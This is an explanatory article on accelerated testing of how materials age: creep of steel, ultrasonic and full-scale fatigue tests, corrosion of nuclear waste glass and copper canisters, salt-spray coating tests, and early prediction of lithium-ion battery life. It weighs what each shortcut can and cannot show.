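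Another method, multiregion analysis, divides the tests wherever the activation energy changes. Sawada considers it accurate when there are enough long tests to measure that change, and considers region splitting more useful when there are not. Analysts can also drop the tests least relevant to long service. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) recommends leaving out tests shorter than 500 hours.

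Other safeguards limit how far analysts extrapolate in time. The European committee checks whether a fitted curve is physically realistic and marks strengths that need what it calls extended time extrapolation. In 2002 it issued only a provisional data sheet for E911, another 9% chromium steel, because it had too few long tests to establish strengths beyond 30,000 hours without such extrapolation. It published more reliable figures in 2005, after the longest available test at 600 °C had reached 87,000 hours.

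Yaguchi and colleagues instead tested steel that had already aged, much as biologists measure ageing clocks in stored blood. Two of their welds came from pipes that had spent about 117,000 hours at 602 °C and 38 MPa. They tested these welds at 600 to 700 °C, including at 40 MPa, close to the stress in service. The logarithm of the time to rupture was linear in 1/T, as the Arrhenius law predicts. Across all the welds, C ranged from about 16 to 21.

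Forecasts from tests of several hundred hours came close to the new results at 600 °C. Varying C within the observed range would multiply the forecast life by 0.75 to 1.45, a modest error when deciding how long to keep an old pipe. But the method does not replace long tests of a new alloy, because the alloy has not yet aged in a power station. Yaguchi and colleagues also acknowledge that temperature affects new grade 91 differently, and that researchers still disagree about whether the effect of temperature stays constant over long service.

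A machine-learning model can fit a more complicated curve than these equations, but it still needs data from the period when the steel weakens. The usual check, on a random sample of tests held back from training, could hide a failure. In the European data of 1995, a random tenth would have contained about 150 broken specimens, of which only about one had lasted more than 50,000 hours, so a model could predict the other 149 well and still miss the late weakening. A better check would be to train the model only on specimens that broke within 10,000 hours and test it on those that lasted more than 50,000. Success would support forecasts over a similar stretch of time, but it could not rule out a mechanism that appears later.

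Reactor designers need to extrapolate much further. Swindeman, Swindeman and colleagues (2007) reviewed nearly 1,700 rupture tests of grade 91 to see whether they could support design values for up to 600,000 hours. In 2019 ASME adopted values for up to 500,000 hours, or 57 years. The steel was less than 50 years old, so nobody could have tested it for that long. The longest test to rupture in the 2005 European database lasted 113,431 hours. Sawada writes that analysts will need very long-term rupture tests and observations of the steel's structure to know whether region splitting suits a 60-year forecast.

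## Fatigue tests at twenty thousand cycles a second

Metal can also fail through fatigue, the gradual cracking of a material under a load that rises and falls. Fatigue can break a part at a stress far below what would break it in a single pull. A paperclip bent back and forth until it snaps has failed by fatigue. Most bridges, aircraft, oil rigs and heart valves that fail unexpectedly also fail this way, according to the materials scientist Tresa Pollock in UC Santa Barbara's *Foreseeing Failure*.

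In dry air, fatigue damage depends mainly on the number of load cycles and much less on how long they take, so testers can save time by cycling the metal faster, without heating it. At 1 hertz (Hz), or one cycle a second, a billion cycles take nearly 32 years. At 30 Hz they take 386 days, and at 20,000 Hz (20 kHz) about 14 hours. If a metal failed after the same number of cycles at any speed, going from 30 Hz to 20 kHz would give an acceleration factor of 667.

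### Why steel seemed to have a safe stress

To find out how long a metal lasts, engineers load specimens at different stresses and count the cycles until each one breaks. They plot the results as an S-N curve, which shows stress amplitude (half the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle) against the number of cycles to failure.

In ordinary steels, the curve slopes down and then levels off after one to ten million cycles, at about half the stress that breaks the steel in a single pull. Engineers called this level the fatigue limit and assumed that steel would never fail below it, though few tests ran long enough to check. Ten million cycles take about 56 hours at 50 Hz, and a full curve needs at least 20 specimens (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Fatigue-Limit Assessment via Infrared Thermography for a High-Strength Steel*). *Specimen Design and Characterization for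 Thin-Walled Components in Very-High-Cycle Fatigue Regime* describes the fatigue limit of some materials as mostly a convention that arose because test machines were slow.

Many parts go through far more than ten million cycles. Car wheels and engine parts may go through several hundred million, according to *Usability of Ultrasonic Frequency Testing for Rapid Generation* (Fitzka, Schönbauer and colleagues, 2021). A mining machine that vibrates at 15 Hz reaches a billion cycles in about two years.

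Longer tests showed that high-strength steels can break after more than ten million cycles, at stresses below the old limit. Furuya, Hirukawa and Takeuchi (2019), in *Gigacycle fatigue in high strength steels*, explain this with two S-N curves. At high stress, cracks start at the surface, and the curve for these failures levels off. At lower stress, they start inside the metal, usually at an inclusion (a speck of impurity), and the curve for these failures keeps falling. Tests stopped at ten million cycles mostly produce surface failures.

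Titanium specimens in *Life Prediction Model for High-Cycle and Very-High-Cycle Fatigue of Ti-6Al-4V Titanium Alloy* also broke after 100 million to a billion cycles at stresses below their apparent fatigue limit. Most aluminium alloys have no fatigue limit, though softer steels may still have one.

### How the ultrasonic test works

An ultrasonic test makes a specimen ring at its own natural frequency, so a small push produces a large stress. For a plain bar, that frequency depends on the length L:

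f = (1/2L) × √(E/ρ)

E is the metal's stiffness and ρ is its density. A plain steel bar that rings at 20 kHz is about 13 centimetres long. Real specimens have a narrow middle, often only a few millimetres thick, so their length differs somewhat from this.

A transducer turns an electrical signal into small vibrations, and a metal horn amplifies them and passes them to the specimen. The two ends of the specimen move in and out. The middle stays in place but stretches and shortens the most, so the specimen usually breaks there. A sensor tracks the movement of one end, and a controller keeps that movement within 1% of the target. Testers calculate the stress by multiplying the strain (the fraction by which the metal stretches) by the metal's stiffness.

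Such fast cycling heats the metal from within, so testers vibrate it in short bursts, pause between them and blow cold air on it. These pauses can use up much of the time saved. In Gorash, Comlekci and colleagues' *Ultrasonic Fatigue Testing of Structural Steel S275JR+AR* (2023), each burst lasted 0.11 seconds, or 2,200 cycles. At the highest stresses, the steel then needed five seconds to cool, which cut the average rate to about 430 Hz, so a billion cycles would take 27 days. Near the fatigue limit, half a second was eventually enough, and a billion cycles would take a little over three days.

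### Whether fast and slow tests agree

How closely results at the two speeds agree varies widely from one metal to another. The table includes results from the three teams that worked with ultrasonic tests and one from *A holistic review on fatigue properties of additively manufactured metals* (2023).

| Metal | Slower test | Result at 20 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Two high-strength steels | 100 Hz | Good agreement |
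| Titanium alloy Ti6Al4V | 55 Hz | Mean life within a factor of 1.1 |
| Aluminium alloy 2024 | 8 to 70 Hz | Mean life 1.3 times as long, within the normal scatter |
| Cast aluminium E319 | 75 Hz | Mean life 5 to 10 times as long |
| 3D-printed nickel alloy Inconel 718 | Conventional speed | Life roughly 10 times as long |
| Structural steel S275 | 15 Hz | Fatigue limit of 340 MPa, against about 210 |

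The result for high-strength steels is particularly useful because Furuya and colleagues ran the slower test to ten billion cycles, which took three years. At 20 kHz, the same number of cycles takes less than six days of vibration.

Fast tests can overstate how long S275, a soft steel common in heavy machinery, will last. One specimen survived ten billion cycles at 20 kHz and 340 MPa, although the same steel deforms permanently at 314 MPa when pulled slowly. Gorash and colleagues fitted a curve by which 275 MPa would break it in about 5,600 cycles at 15 Hz. About 82% of this steel is ferrite, a form of iron that resists deformation more when the load changes quickly, so it cracks later in a fast test than it would in working machinery.

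Gorash and colleagues found that the fast and slow curves differed by an average of 167.7 MPa. Subtracting this from the fast-test figure of 340 MPa gives a limit of about 172 MPa, which is safely below the 210 MPa they expected from the slow tests. But the slow tests confirmed 210 MPa only up to ten million cycles, so the correction has not been checked at a billion cycles, where engineers most need it.

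Heat can also distort a result. One S275 specimen at 400 MPa reached 200 °C shortly before it broke, even with the longest pauses. Such differences in method may explain some of the disagreement between laboratories. Japan standardised the ultrasonic test in 2017, but there is no generally accepted international standard.

Cracks that start inside the metal seem to depend less on test speed. Air cannot reach them, and they start at an inclusion rather than in soft ferrite. Fitzka and colleagues describe a stainless steel that lasted longer in fast twisting tests because its cracks began in ferrite grains. When researchers gave the specimens artificial defects large enough to start the cracks instead, the difference between fast and slow tests disappeared. Internal cracks can also grow very slowly. Furuya changed the load at set intervals to leave marks on the fracture surface, then used the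 marks to measure crack growth. Small cracks advanced by less than the spacing between atoms per cycle on average.

The type of metal does not always show whether test speed will affect the result. Fitzka and colleagues concluded from several studies that test speed does not affect nickel alloys, yet the printed Inconel, a nickel alloy, lasted ten times as long at 20 kHz. A laboratory working with a new alloy therefore needs to run at least some slow tests on the same batch.

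### When each cycle needs time

The cast aluminium lasted longer at 20 kHz because its cracks closed before enough water vapour from the air could reach their tips. The vapour reacts with fresh metal there and makes it brittle. The damage depends on the vapour pressure divided by the frequency, and going from 75 Hz to 20 kHz cuts this ratio by a factor of 267. Putting the specimen in distilled water raises the water pressure about a thousandfold, and specimens in water lasted about as long at 20 kHz as specimens in air did at 75 Hz.

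This is a mild case of corrosion fatigue, in which repeated loading and a corrosive environment damage a metal together. Seawater is a harder case. The damage depends on time as well as cycles, so a fast test in seawater gives much the same result as a test in air (Mehmanparast and Vidament, 2021, *An accelerated corrosion fatigue testing methodology for offshore wind applications*). The steel tests in *Prediction of Corrosive Fatigue Life of Submarine Pipelines* therefore ran at 10 Hz in air but only 0.5 Hz in seawater.

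Hydrogen can require even slower tests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Study on Hydrogen-Induced Crack Propagation of X80 Steel*, tested a steel used in gas pipelines, which may also carry hydrogen in future. Cracks grew by up to a hundredth of a millimetre per cycle at 0.02 Hz, but generally by less than a thousandth at 0.5 Hz. Hydrogen atoms move through the steel to the crack tip and weaken the steel there, and a longer cycle gives more of them time to arrive. A fast test would therefore make the pipe look safer than it is, since the pressure in a real pipeline may take more than a day to complete one cycle. At 0.02 Hz, 10,000 cycles take as long as ten billion do at 20 kHz.

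Below some frequency, slowing the test further may make no difference, because hydrogen already has enough time to act. *Computational predictions of hydrogen-assisted fatigue crack growth* (2024) describes a computer model in which this threshold is roughly 0.1 Hz for a pressure-vessel steel under high loads. If the threshold is real, a test at that frequency could replace a test thousands of times slower. But Wang and colleagues cite experiments that supplied hydrogen by an electrical method, and in these, cracks grew faster per cycle as the frequency fell from 0.5 Hz towards 0.00001 Hz. Testers would need to find the threshold for each steel and source of hydrogen before relying on it.

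Another shortcut is to corrode the metal first and cycle it quickly afterwards. Gorash and colleagues soaked S275 steel specimens in salt water, and cracks then grew directly from the corrosion pits. At 340 MPa, the steel's expected life fell to about 1.2 million cycles. However, soaking beforehand leaves out corrosion during crack growth. In Jiang, Wang and colleagues' *The Study on Fatigue Crack Growth Rate of 4130X Material* (2024), cracks in steel that had spent 48 hours in a hydrogen sulfide solution at first grew about 1.26 times as fast as cracks in untreated steel, and the difference then shrank. When the steel stayed in the solution during a test at 0.01 Hz, cracks grew four times as fast as they did in air at the same frequency.

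Mehmanparast and Vidament propose warming the seawater instead, because in earlier experiments cracks grew faster in warmer water. Like any test that uses heat, this one would need a reliable way to convert its results to the temperature of use.

### Estimating strength before the metal breaks

Testers can also try to shorten the wait by measuring something that happens before the specimen breaks. Zhao and colleagues measured the heat that a metal gives off under repeated loading, which rises more steeply above a certain stress. They watched three specimens of bearing steel with an infrared camera and raised the stress in 11 steps of about 500 seconds each, or about an hour and a half per specimen.

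Conventional tests had put the steel's fatigue limit at about 800 MPa. The stress at which the temperature began to rise more steeply gave estimates of 772, 787 and 841 MPa, which were off by up to 5%. When the team instead calculated the heat released by the damage itself, the estimates were 789, 791 and 793 MPa, all within 1.4%. That accuracy is impressive for a steel that warmed by only about 1 °C. However, 800 MPa is the steel's strength at ten million cycles, and Fitzka and colleagues show a specimen of the same type of steel that broke from an internal inclusion after 2.4 billion cycles. The heat method may therefore predict the traditional fatigue limit well without predicting failures that occur much later.

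Cracks can also give an early signal, because a growing crack makes a specimen less stiff and so lowers its natural frequency. *Integrated physics-informed learning and resonance process signature for the prediction of fatigue* (2025) uses this effect, which lets testers stop at a chosen drop in frequency instead of waiting for the specimen to break. Engineers can also use measured crack growth in a formula to calculate how fast a crack will grow under other loads. Wang and colleagues' formula for steel in hydrogen had an average error below 10%, though they checked it against the experiments they had based it on.

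*On the origins of fatigue strength in crystalline metallic materials* (2022) reports that slip, the sliding of layers of atoms past each other, could predict a metal's fatigue strength from the first cycle, the earliest signal so far. The slip appears as narrow bands under a microscope. Some bands vanish by the end of the cycle, but a small fraction remain, and Pollock says the metal failed at these bands a billion cycles later. She found the same straight-line relationship between slip and fatigue strength across very different metals. The method would save the most time on new alloys that fail in this way, but examining the surface could miss a crack that will start at an inclusion deep inside.

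### Testing a whole aircraft

Tests on small specimens can also overestimate the strength of a large part. In one high-strength steel, specimens with 76 times as much highly stressed metal lasted about a tenth as long, because a larger piece is more likely to contain a large inclusion. Aircraft makers therefore test thousands of small samples, then parts and assemblies, and finally a complete airframe.

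Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026) describes a fatigue test on the fourth 777-9 the company built. Hydraulic machinery bends the wings and loads the fuselage while air pressurises the cabin, simulating flights from gate to gate. Most of these flights are short hops in good weather, and a few reproduce thunderstorms over mountains. The rig completes about 160 flights a day and had passed 63,000 by July 2026. Its target is 120,000, or more than three aircraft lifetimes. An airliner making four flights a day would take 82 years to reach that total, while the rig would take about 750 days if it never stopped.

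The extra lifetimes partly make up for testing only one aircraft. If times to failure follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 3, one airframe that lasts three lifetimes without failing provides as much evidence as 27 airframes that each last one lifetime.

The rig can skip hours of steady cruising, but it cannot run anywhere near 20 kHz. A plain aluminium bar as long as the original 777's 60.9-metre wingspan would naturally vibrate lengthwise at only about 42 Hz. This vibration would also produce one fixed pattern of stress, whereas a flight puts different loads on the wings, tail and cabin in a particular order. Inertia is an even greater obstacle, because acceleration rises with the square of the frequency. A wing tip that moves a metre above and below its resting position once a second reaches about four times the acceleration of gravity, and at 20 kHz it would reach more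 than a billion times.

Not all of the time an airframe test takes is irreducible. Lv's *Discussion of Speeding Up Fatigue Test of Full-Scale Aircraft* (2025) compares the original 777 with a smaller Chinese airliner.

| | Boeing 777 | Chinese airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flights | 120,000 (three lifetimes) | 100,000 (four lifetimes) |
| Average length of a simulated flight | 3 min 40 s | 20 min |
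| Total loading time at that average | 10 months | 3.8 years |
| Length of the whole test | 2 years | 8 years |

Lv attributes the slower Chinese test partly to the difficulty of synchronizing 98 hydraulic actuators and partly to daily stops for inspection. Staff found more than 700 cracks, most of them by eye. Boeing removed many secondary parts and used strain sensors to decide where to inspect. Better sensors and planning could therefore shorten such tests considerably without making the metal crack sooner.

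Military tests can take longer. Aerospace Testing International (2021) reports that Australia's test of a Hawk training jet took 14 years to cover five lifetimes, or 50,000 flight hours, which would take less than six years to fly nonstop. The test of the MQ-9B drone covered three lifetimes between December 2022 and October 2025, and engineers deliberately damaged the airframe for the third, according to Aerospace Testing International. A three-year test exposes an airframe to only three years of corrosion, however many flights the rig simulates.

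## Corrosion of nuclear waste glass and containers

A container for nuclear waste has to last far longer than anyone can test it. On 22 October 2026, Finland licensed the world's first permanent underground store for used reactor fuel. According to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026), the store's operator, Posiva, will seal the fuel in copper canisters and pack them in clay 430 metres down in the bedrock to isolate the waste for at least 100,000 years.

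France, Britain and several other countries reprocess used fuel and melt the most radioactive leftovers into glass. Groundwater will eventually reach that glass, and forecasts of how fast it will dissolve cover 1,000 to a million years. The longest experiments on such glass have lasted 25 to 52 years. A forecast for 100,000 years goes almost two thousand times beyond the longest of these, whereas reactor designers extrapolate about fourfold beyond their longest creep tests. Researchers therefore rely on the chemistry of corrosion, models, and objects that have spent centuries in water or soil.

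### Three stages of glass corrosion

*Forty years of durability assessment of nuclear waste glass by standard methods* (Thorpe, Neeway and colleagues, 2021) explains that glass corrodes in up to three stages. Corrosion is fastest in the first stage, when hydrogen from the water replaces sodium near the surface and water breaks the silicon-oxygen bonds that hold the glass together. As silica builds up in the water, a gel forms on the glass. Water then has to diffuse through the gel to reach fresh glass, so corrosion slows to a residual rate, often thousands of times lower. In some cases there is a third stage, in which crystals called zeolites form and corrosion speeds up again, probably because the zeolites take silica out of the water or weaken the gel.

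How long the glass lasts depends mainly on how much time it spends in each stage of corrosion. According to slides from SUMGLASS (2023), a meeting on nuclear glass, a glass block would last 100 to 1,000 years at the initial rate, which is measured in micrometres a day, and 100,000 to a million years at the residual rate, which is measured in nanometres a year.

For water of a given acidity, the standard formula for the rate is

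rate = A e^(−E/kT) × (1 − Q/K)

The first part of the formula is the Arrhenius law, as in the creep tests. Q measures how much dissolved glass the water contains, and K is the value of Q at which the water is saturated. In pure water Q is zero and the glass dissolves at its maximum rate. When Q reaches 90% of K, the rate is a tenth of that. At saturation the formula gives a rate of zero, but real glass keeps corroding slowly. The model for the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State therefore adds a constant rate at which hydrogen replaces sodium. A French model called GRAAL instead calculates how fast water and dissolved glass can pass through the surface layer. Researchers have checked GRAAL against archaeological glass, but by 2021 nobody had applied it successfully to a wide range of glasses.

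The third stage is the hardest to predict, because zeolites can take a long time to form. To avoid the wait, researchers placed zeolite crystals on the surface of a simple reference glass. Corrosion sped up in very alkaline water, but the effect weakened at lower temperatures and lower pH. At about pH 9, the level this glass produces in pure water, they could no longer detect it. Even the fastest renewed corrosion stayed below the initial rate. The experiment did not test whether or when zeolites would form in a repository.

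Corrosion can also speed up for physical reasons. In one recent experiment, an apparent third stage came from new cracks that exposed fresh glass. Ojovan argues in *On alteration rate renewal stage of nuclear waste glass corrosion* that such changes near the surface can easily make elements escape faster.

Because of these uncertainties, many safety assessments assume that the glass dissolves at its fastest rate throughout. Laboratories can measure that rate in weeks or months, so this assumption gives a cautious upper limit without a very long wait. But it also gives the glass little credit for its durability, so the clay and rock have to provide more of the protection. The limit is a rate per square metre, so it holds only if the assessment allows for enough surface area from cracks.

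### What heat and grinding do to the test

Laboratories speed up glass corrosion mainly by heating the water, often to 90 °C, and by grinding the glass so that more of its surface touches the same amount of water. Thorpe and colleagues' review gives the time that SON68, a non-radioactive copy of French waste glass, took to reach its residual rate in pure water at 90 °C:

| Glass surface per cubic metre of water | Time to reach the residual rate |
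|---|---|
| 12 square metres | 365 days |
| 80 square metres | 100 days |
| 2,000 square metres | 10 days |

Grinding shortened the test by almost a year, but raising the surface area 167-fold cut the wait only about 36-fold, so testers cannot convert one result to another in proportion to surface area. Water chemistry also affects the wait. Brandt, Caes and colleagues used a very large glass surface too, but in strongly alkaline water at 70 °C, SON68 was only approaching its residual rate near the end of a roughly 1,500-day experiment.

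A powder reaches the slow stage quickly because it soon saturates the water around it. But in a repository, groundwater may slowly carry dissolved silica away. *A 25-year laboratory experiment on French SON68 nuclear glass* tested this case by keeping a block of the glass at 90 °C for 25.75 years in slowly renewed artificial groundwater. Researchers sampled the water 163 times. After the first few months, the glass dissolved at a steady 0.006 grams per square metre a day, about 20 times the residual rate in a sealed vessel at the same temperature.

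By the end, corrosion had altered the glass to an average depth of 28 micrometres, or just over a micrometre a year. At that rate, it would reach about 11 centimetres in 100,000 years, compared with about half a centimetre at a rate 20 times lower. Neither figure is a forecast, since a real repository would cool long before then, but the difference shows how strongly corrosion depends on the flow of water. Even with very precise measurements, a long test of a sealed powder would have given the lower figure.

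Heat can distort the result because it does not speed up every step equally. For the reference glass, the initial stage has an activation energy of about 0.8 electronvolts, so the Arrhenius law predicts that it runs about 60 times as fast at 90 °C as at 40 °C. Diffusion typically has an activation energy nearer 0.4 electronvolts, so the same heating makes it only about eight times as fast. A hot test therefore changes the relative rates at which the glass breaks down and water and silica move through the gel. Still higher temperatures also change the products. Steam tests at up to 200 °C produce altered layers within weeks, but they favour minerals that form in hot conditions, and results can vary even when the same operator repeats the test.

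Grinding also introduces errors. Fine dust clings to the grains and dissolves first. In one test at 22 °C, unwashed powder released twice as much material as washed powder. Later the grains can clump together, which hides part of their surface and makes the residual rate look too low.

A short test can also overstate or understate long-term corrosion. In an experiment at 50 °C, the reference glass's corrosion rate was still falling after 454 days, so an earlier measurement would have overstated its long-term rate. A test that ends early could also miss a return to fast corrosion. Most standard tests last a month or less. Thorpe and colleagues point out that longer ones are rare partly because a doctorate lasts three to five years and many research contracts are short.

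### Old glass as a check

Researchers can check laboratory corrosion rates against volcanic glass that is up to millions of years old and manufactured glass that is up to thousands of years old. If they know roughly when a piece first came into contact with water, they can compare its altered layer with what those rates predict. *Alteration of archeological and natural analogs for radioactive waste glass* (Marcial, Chesnutt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a comparison for volcanic basalt glass aged from several thousand to a few million years. The glass had altered at an average rate similar to that measured late in the reaction in sealed laboratory vessels. This is the best evidence that a slow rate can persist for as long as a repository needs, but the comparison is inexact because nobody knows how long each piece was in contact with water.

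The most useful Roman glass comes from a ship that sank off the island of Embiez, in southern France, about 1,800 years ago. The wreck held eighteen tonnes of raw glass in blocks of up to 25 kilograms, according to the French Ministry of Culture's *Ouest Embiez 1 (Var)*. The blocks had cooled quickly and cracked, as nuclear glass does. Researchers found that the outer cracks, where seawater kept flowing, corroded at close to the initial laboratory rate, and the inner cracks more slowly. This confirmed that both rates apply over centuries, in different parts of the same block. The activation energy for the Roman glass's corrosion was 76.5 kilojoules per mole, close to the 71 measured for SON68. *Study of archaeological analogs for the validation of nuclear glass long-term behavior* reports that a model of these processes could reproduce the alteration of a cracked block over the 1,800 years.

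Results from another wreck were less reassuring. The *Albion* sank off Margate, England, in 1765, and divers recovered its glass ingots 220 years later. For *Comparison of naturally altered archaeological glasses from a marine environment*, Thorpe, Aldred and colleagues cut fresh pieces from inside the ingots and kept them in hot artificial seawater for up to a year. These pieces formed mostly magnesium silicates and lead sulphate, whereas the ingots had formed iron silicates and phosphates of lead and calcium.

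The difference came largely from what the sea supplied. Iron made up less than 0.1% of the atoms in the original glass but more than 20% in parts of the altered layer. The added iron probably came from the sediment or the ship's rusting fittings, and the phosphorus probably came from living things around the wreck. Small colonial animals called bryozoans had also grown on the ingots, and the glass had cracked more beneath them. Heating a closed vessel speeds up the reactions inside it but does not add iron or animals from outside. Since the minerals in the altered layer can affect how well it protects the glass, the *Albion* ingots suggest caution about laboratory forecasts. However, lead glass in a shallow sea is a poor match for nuclear glass deep in rock.

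Surroundings can affect corrosion more than age does. Marcial and colleagues found a layer only about 2 micrometres thick on copper slag that had spent at least 1,200 years in the desert at Timna, in Israel. On a 2,600-year-old bead from damp soil in Poland, the layer was up to 59 micrometres thick. The slag and the bead also differ in composition, so climate may not explain all of the difference in thickness.

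All of this evidence comes from glass that survived. If nine out of ten Roman beads in wet soil had dissolved completely, archaeologists would find only the tenth and might conclude that Roman glass lasts well. Marcial and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, because they could not sample important archaeological sites at random and had to use what was available. Surviving glass can also lose its altered layer, which makes it look less corroded than it was. Drying and handling probably removed this layer from some of the *Albion* ingots.

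One way to avoid this bias is to bury the glass deliberately and record every piece. Researchers did this in 1970 in a limestone mound at Ballidon, England. In *Insights into long term glass corrosion mechanisms from the Ballidon experiment*, Thorpe, Fisher and Manifold (2025) examined samples after 52 years and found that the thickness of the altered layer did not reliably show how much glass had dissolved. This weakens the comparisons with volcanic glass, which rely on thickness. None of these old glasses contained nuclear waste, and experiments on radioactive glass have given conflicting results on whether radiation speeds up corrosion greatly or hardly at all.

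### The Swedish copper canister

Sweden, like Finland, plans to bury its used fuel in canisters with a copper shell five centimetres thick. For the shell to last 100,000 years, it must corrode by less than half a micrometre a year on average, without any pit or crack going through it sooner.

SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's nuclear waste, expects most corrosion to come from two sources. At first, oxygen trapped in the closed tunnels will attack the copper, until minerals and microbes use up the oxygen. After that, the main threat is sulphide in the groundwater, which has to diffuse through the clay to reach the canister. Radiation from the fuel can add a little more corrosion by producing nitric acid in moist air and other reactive substances in water.

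A bronze cannon from the warship *Kronan*, which sank in the Baltic in 1676, gives some support for slow corrosion. It lay in clay for three centuries and corroded by about 0.15 micrometres a year. At that rate, five centimetres of copper would last more than 300,000 years. But the cannon was cold and unirradiated, and it has the same bias as old glass, because only objects that survived can be measured.

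Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm challenged the more basic assumption, from standard chemistry, that copper in pure, oxygen-free water stops reacting once a minute trace of hydrogen has built up. They reported that the copper kept releasing hydrogen, which they took as a sign of continuing corrosion. If they were right, and the hydrogen could escape through the clay, water would slowly corrode the canister even after the oxygen had gone.

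The dispute was about where the hydrogen came from. It could have come from copper reacting with water, from hydrogen already in the metal, or from the test vessel. A review for Canada's nuclear waste organisation, NWMO (2016), recommended that researchers concentrate on identifying the hydrogen's source. Unlike a forecast of the residual corrosion rate of glass, this is a question that careful short experiments could in principle answer, because it concerns whether a reaction occurs at all.

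A long test shows how much a metal has corroded but not when, if researchers examine it only at the end. SKB buried heated copper tubes in clay at its underground laboratory at Äspö in 1999 and dug up two sets 20 years later. It attributed the corrosion mainly to trapped oxygen, while critics saw signs of other processes. If most of the corrosion happened in the first year, the copper could last almost indefinitely, but if it happened at a steady rate, it would continue. A longer test would not settle this unless someone also measured the oxygen or dug up tubes at several dates.

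In January 2018, Sweden's Land and Environment Court (2018) told the government that it should allow the repository only if SKB resolved the uncertainties about the canister. The court listed five:

- corrosion in oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide, including where groundwater evaporates against the hot canister and leaves salt behind
- cracking under the combined effect of sulphide and stress
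- hydrogen making the copper brittle
- the effect of radiation on these processes

The court accepted the site, the rock and the clay. In SKB's *The Land and Environment Court’s statement in the environmental licensing process*, managing director Eva Halldén conceded that the company had not fully answered the five questions about copper. But SKB maintained that none of these issues would threaten long-term safety, and the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority supported its application.

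The regulator and the court disagreed partly about how much SKB had to establish in advance. SKB's *Further documentation will provide clearer answers regarding the copper canister* explains that nuclear law licenses a repository in steps, each with an updated safety analysis. Some questions can therefore stay open during construction. The court applied environmental law and wanted the evidence before the government gave permission.

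SKB then submitted about twenty new reports and papers. Scully and Hicks (2019) examined SKB's progress on all five points for the regulator in *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information*, and researchers at KTH (2019) sent the government more than fifty pages on the same points. The government approved the repository in January 2022, and SKB broke ground at Forsmark, north of Stockholm, three years later. Research continues during construction, and in June 2026 the government approved the next stage of the national research programme (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar*, 2026).

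Finland has also allowed for new evidence. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), Posiva must submit an updated case for long-term safety within ten years. It plans to fill about 3,300 canisters, at most 60 a year, and to close the repository in the 2120s. Test canisters buried today could provide a century of results before then. That is a thousandth of the time the canisters must last, but five times as long as the Äspö test and long enough to reveal an unexpectedly fast form of corrosion.

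### Salt fog and outdoor weather

Everyday coatings are easier to test, because their makers can hang painted steel outdoors and inspect it a few years later. But the usual shortcut, the salt-spray test, often ranks coatings in the wrong order. In this test, which became an American standard in 1939, painted or galvanised panels stand in a warm cabinet filled with a continuous fog of 5% salt water, and testers record how long each panel takes to rust or blister.

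Nineteen coatings for steel in locks, weirs and similar structures went through both the salt-spray test and five years of exposure at four outdoor locations, where the panels hung in the air, in the splash zone and under water. The salt-spray results correlated positively with the outdoor results in only six of 12 comparisons. The two agreed very well at a freshwater site in Trier, Germany. They disagreed most for coatings without a zinc primer, which passed the salt-spray test but failed outdoors.

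A likely reason is that the cabinet never lets the panels dry. When a wet surface dries outdoors, the salt on it becomes more concentrated and oxygen reaches the metal more easily, so steel can rust quickly. Zinc can form a protective layer during dry spells by reacting with carbon dioxide from the air. Constant fog prevents both effects, so it tends to make zinc look worse against steel than it would outdoors. The salt may also not suit the place being simulated. The GalvInfo Center's *Corrosion* (2017) notes that zinc-coated steel corrodes differently in air polluted with sulphides.

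Sunlight is also missing. *Accelerated Corrosion Testing of Industrial Maintenance Paints* combined corrosion cycles with ultraviolet light, which markedly affected how well the paints protected the steel. The test ran for 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks, and the paper compared it with up to 27 months of exposure by the sea. The GalvInfo Center reports that some producers have had better results with a salt-spray test that alternates fog with drying, which ranked materials much as real service did. The cycles take longer to set up than a constant fog, but a producer can check the ranking against outdoor panels within a few years.

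## Predicting battery life from the first cycles

A lithium-ion cell wears out far sooner than a copper canister, but its maker has to wait for cells to wear out again with every new design. Battery warranties typically last eight years for electric cars and ten years for grid storage, according to *"Knees" in lithium-ion battery aging trajectories* (Attia, Bills and colleagues, 2022).

When a cell charges, lithium ions leave the positive electrode, cross a liquid electrolyte and lodge in the negative electrode, usually graphite. They return when the cell discharges. Some of the lithium reacts with the electrolyte and gets stuck in a solid layer on the graphite, so less remains to carry charge. This reaction goes on all the time and speeds up with use, as *One law to rule them all* (2019) explains. The layer partly shields the graphite, so its growth slows, and its thickness increases roughly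 with the square root of time. With use, the electrodes also lose material that can hold lithium, and fast charging can coat the graphite with lithium metal (plating).

Engineers usually treat a cell as worn out when its capacity has fallen to 80% of the rated value. Its cycle life is the number of charge-discharge cycles it takes to reach that point. At two hours a cycle, 1,000 cycles take 83 days and 5,000 take almost 14 months. Testers can't just raise the current to finish sooner, because fast charging sharply shortens a cell's life and can cause plating that gentler use would not.

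### A signal before the capacity falls

Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019) introduced the current form of early prediction in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*. They charged 124 commercial cells of the same model using 72 fast-charging protocols and ran them until they wore out. The cells lasted from about 150 to 2,300 cycles and averaged 806.

Capacity itself gave almost no early warning. At cycle 100, 81% of the cells held slightly more charge than at the start, and the correlation between capacity at that point and the logarithm of cycle life was only 0.27. The team looked instead at how each cell delivered its charge. As a cell discharges, its voltage falls, and Q(V) is the charge it has delivered by the time the voltage reaches V. Subtracting the curve for cycle 10 from the curve for cycle 100 gives

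ΔQ(V) = Q₁₀₀(V) − Q₁₀(V)

The difference is zero at every voltage if nothing in the cell has changed, but it varies with voltage if the cell delivers the same total charge at slightly different voltages. The team used the variance of this difference as its main predictor, and cells with a larger variance wore out sooner.

Severson and colleagues fitted their models to 41 cells and tested them on 43 others, then on 40 more that they cycled only after the models were finished. On these 40 cells, the variance alone predicted cycle life with an average error of about 11%. A model that also used measurements such as temperature and internal resistance did only slightly better, at 10.7%. Guessing that every cell would last as long as the average training cell gave an error of 36%. The published abstract gives 9.1% as the best models' error. The researchers could also sort cells into two groups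 by cycle life after only five cycles, with 4.9% in the wrong group. For an average cell, stopping at cycle 100 cuts the test to about an eighth of its length.

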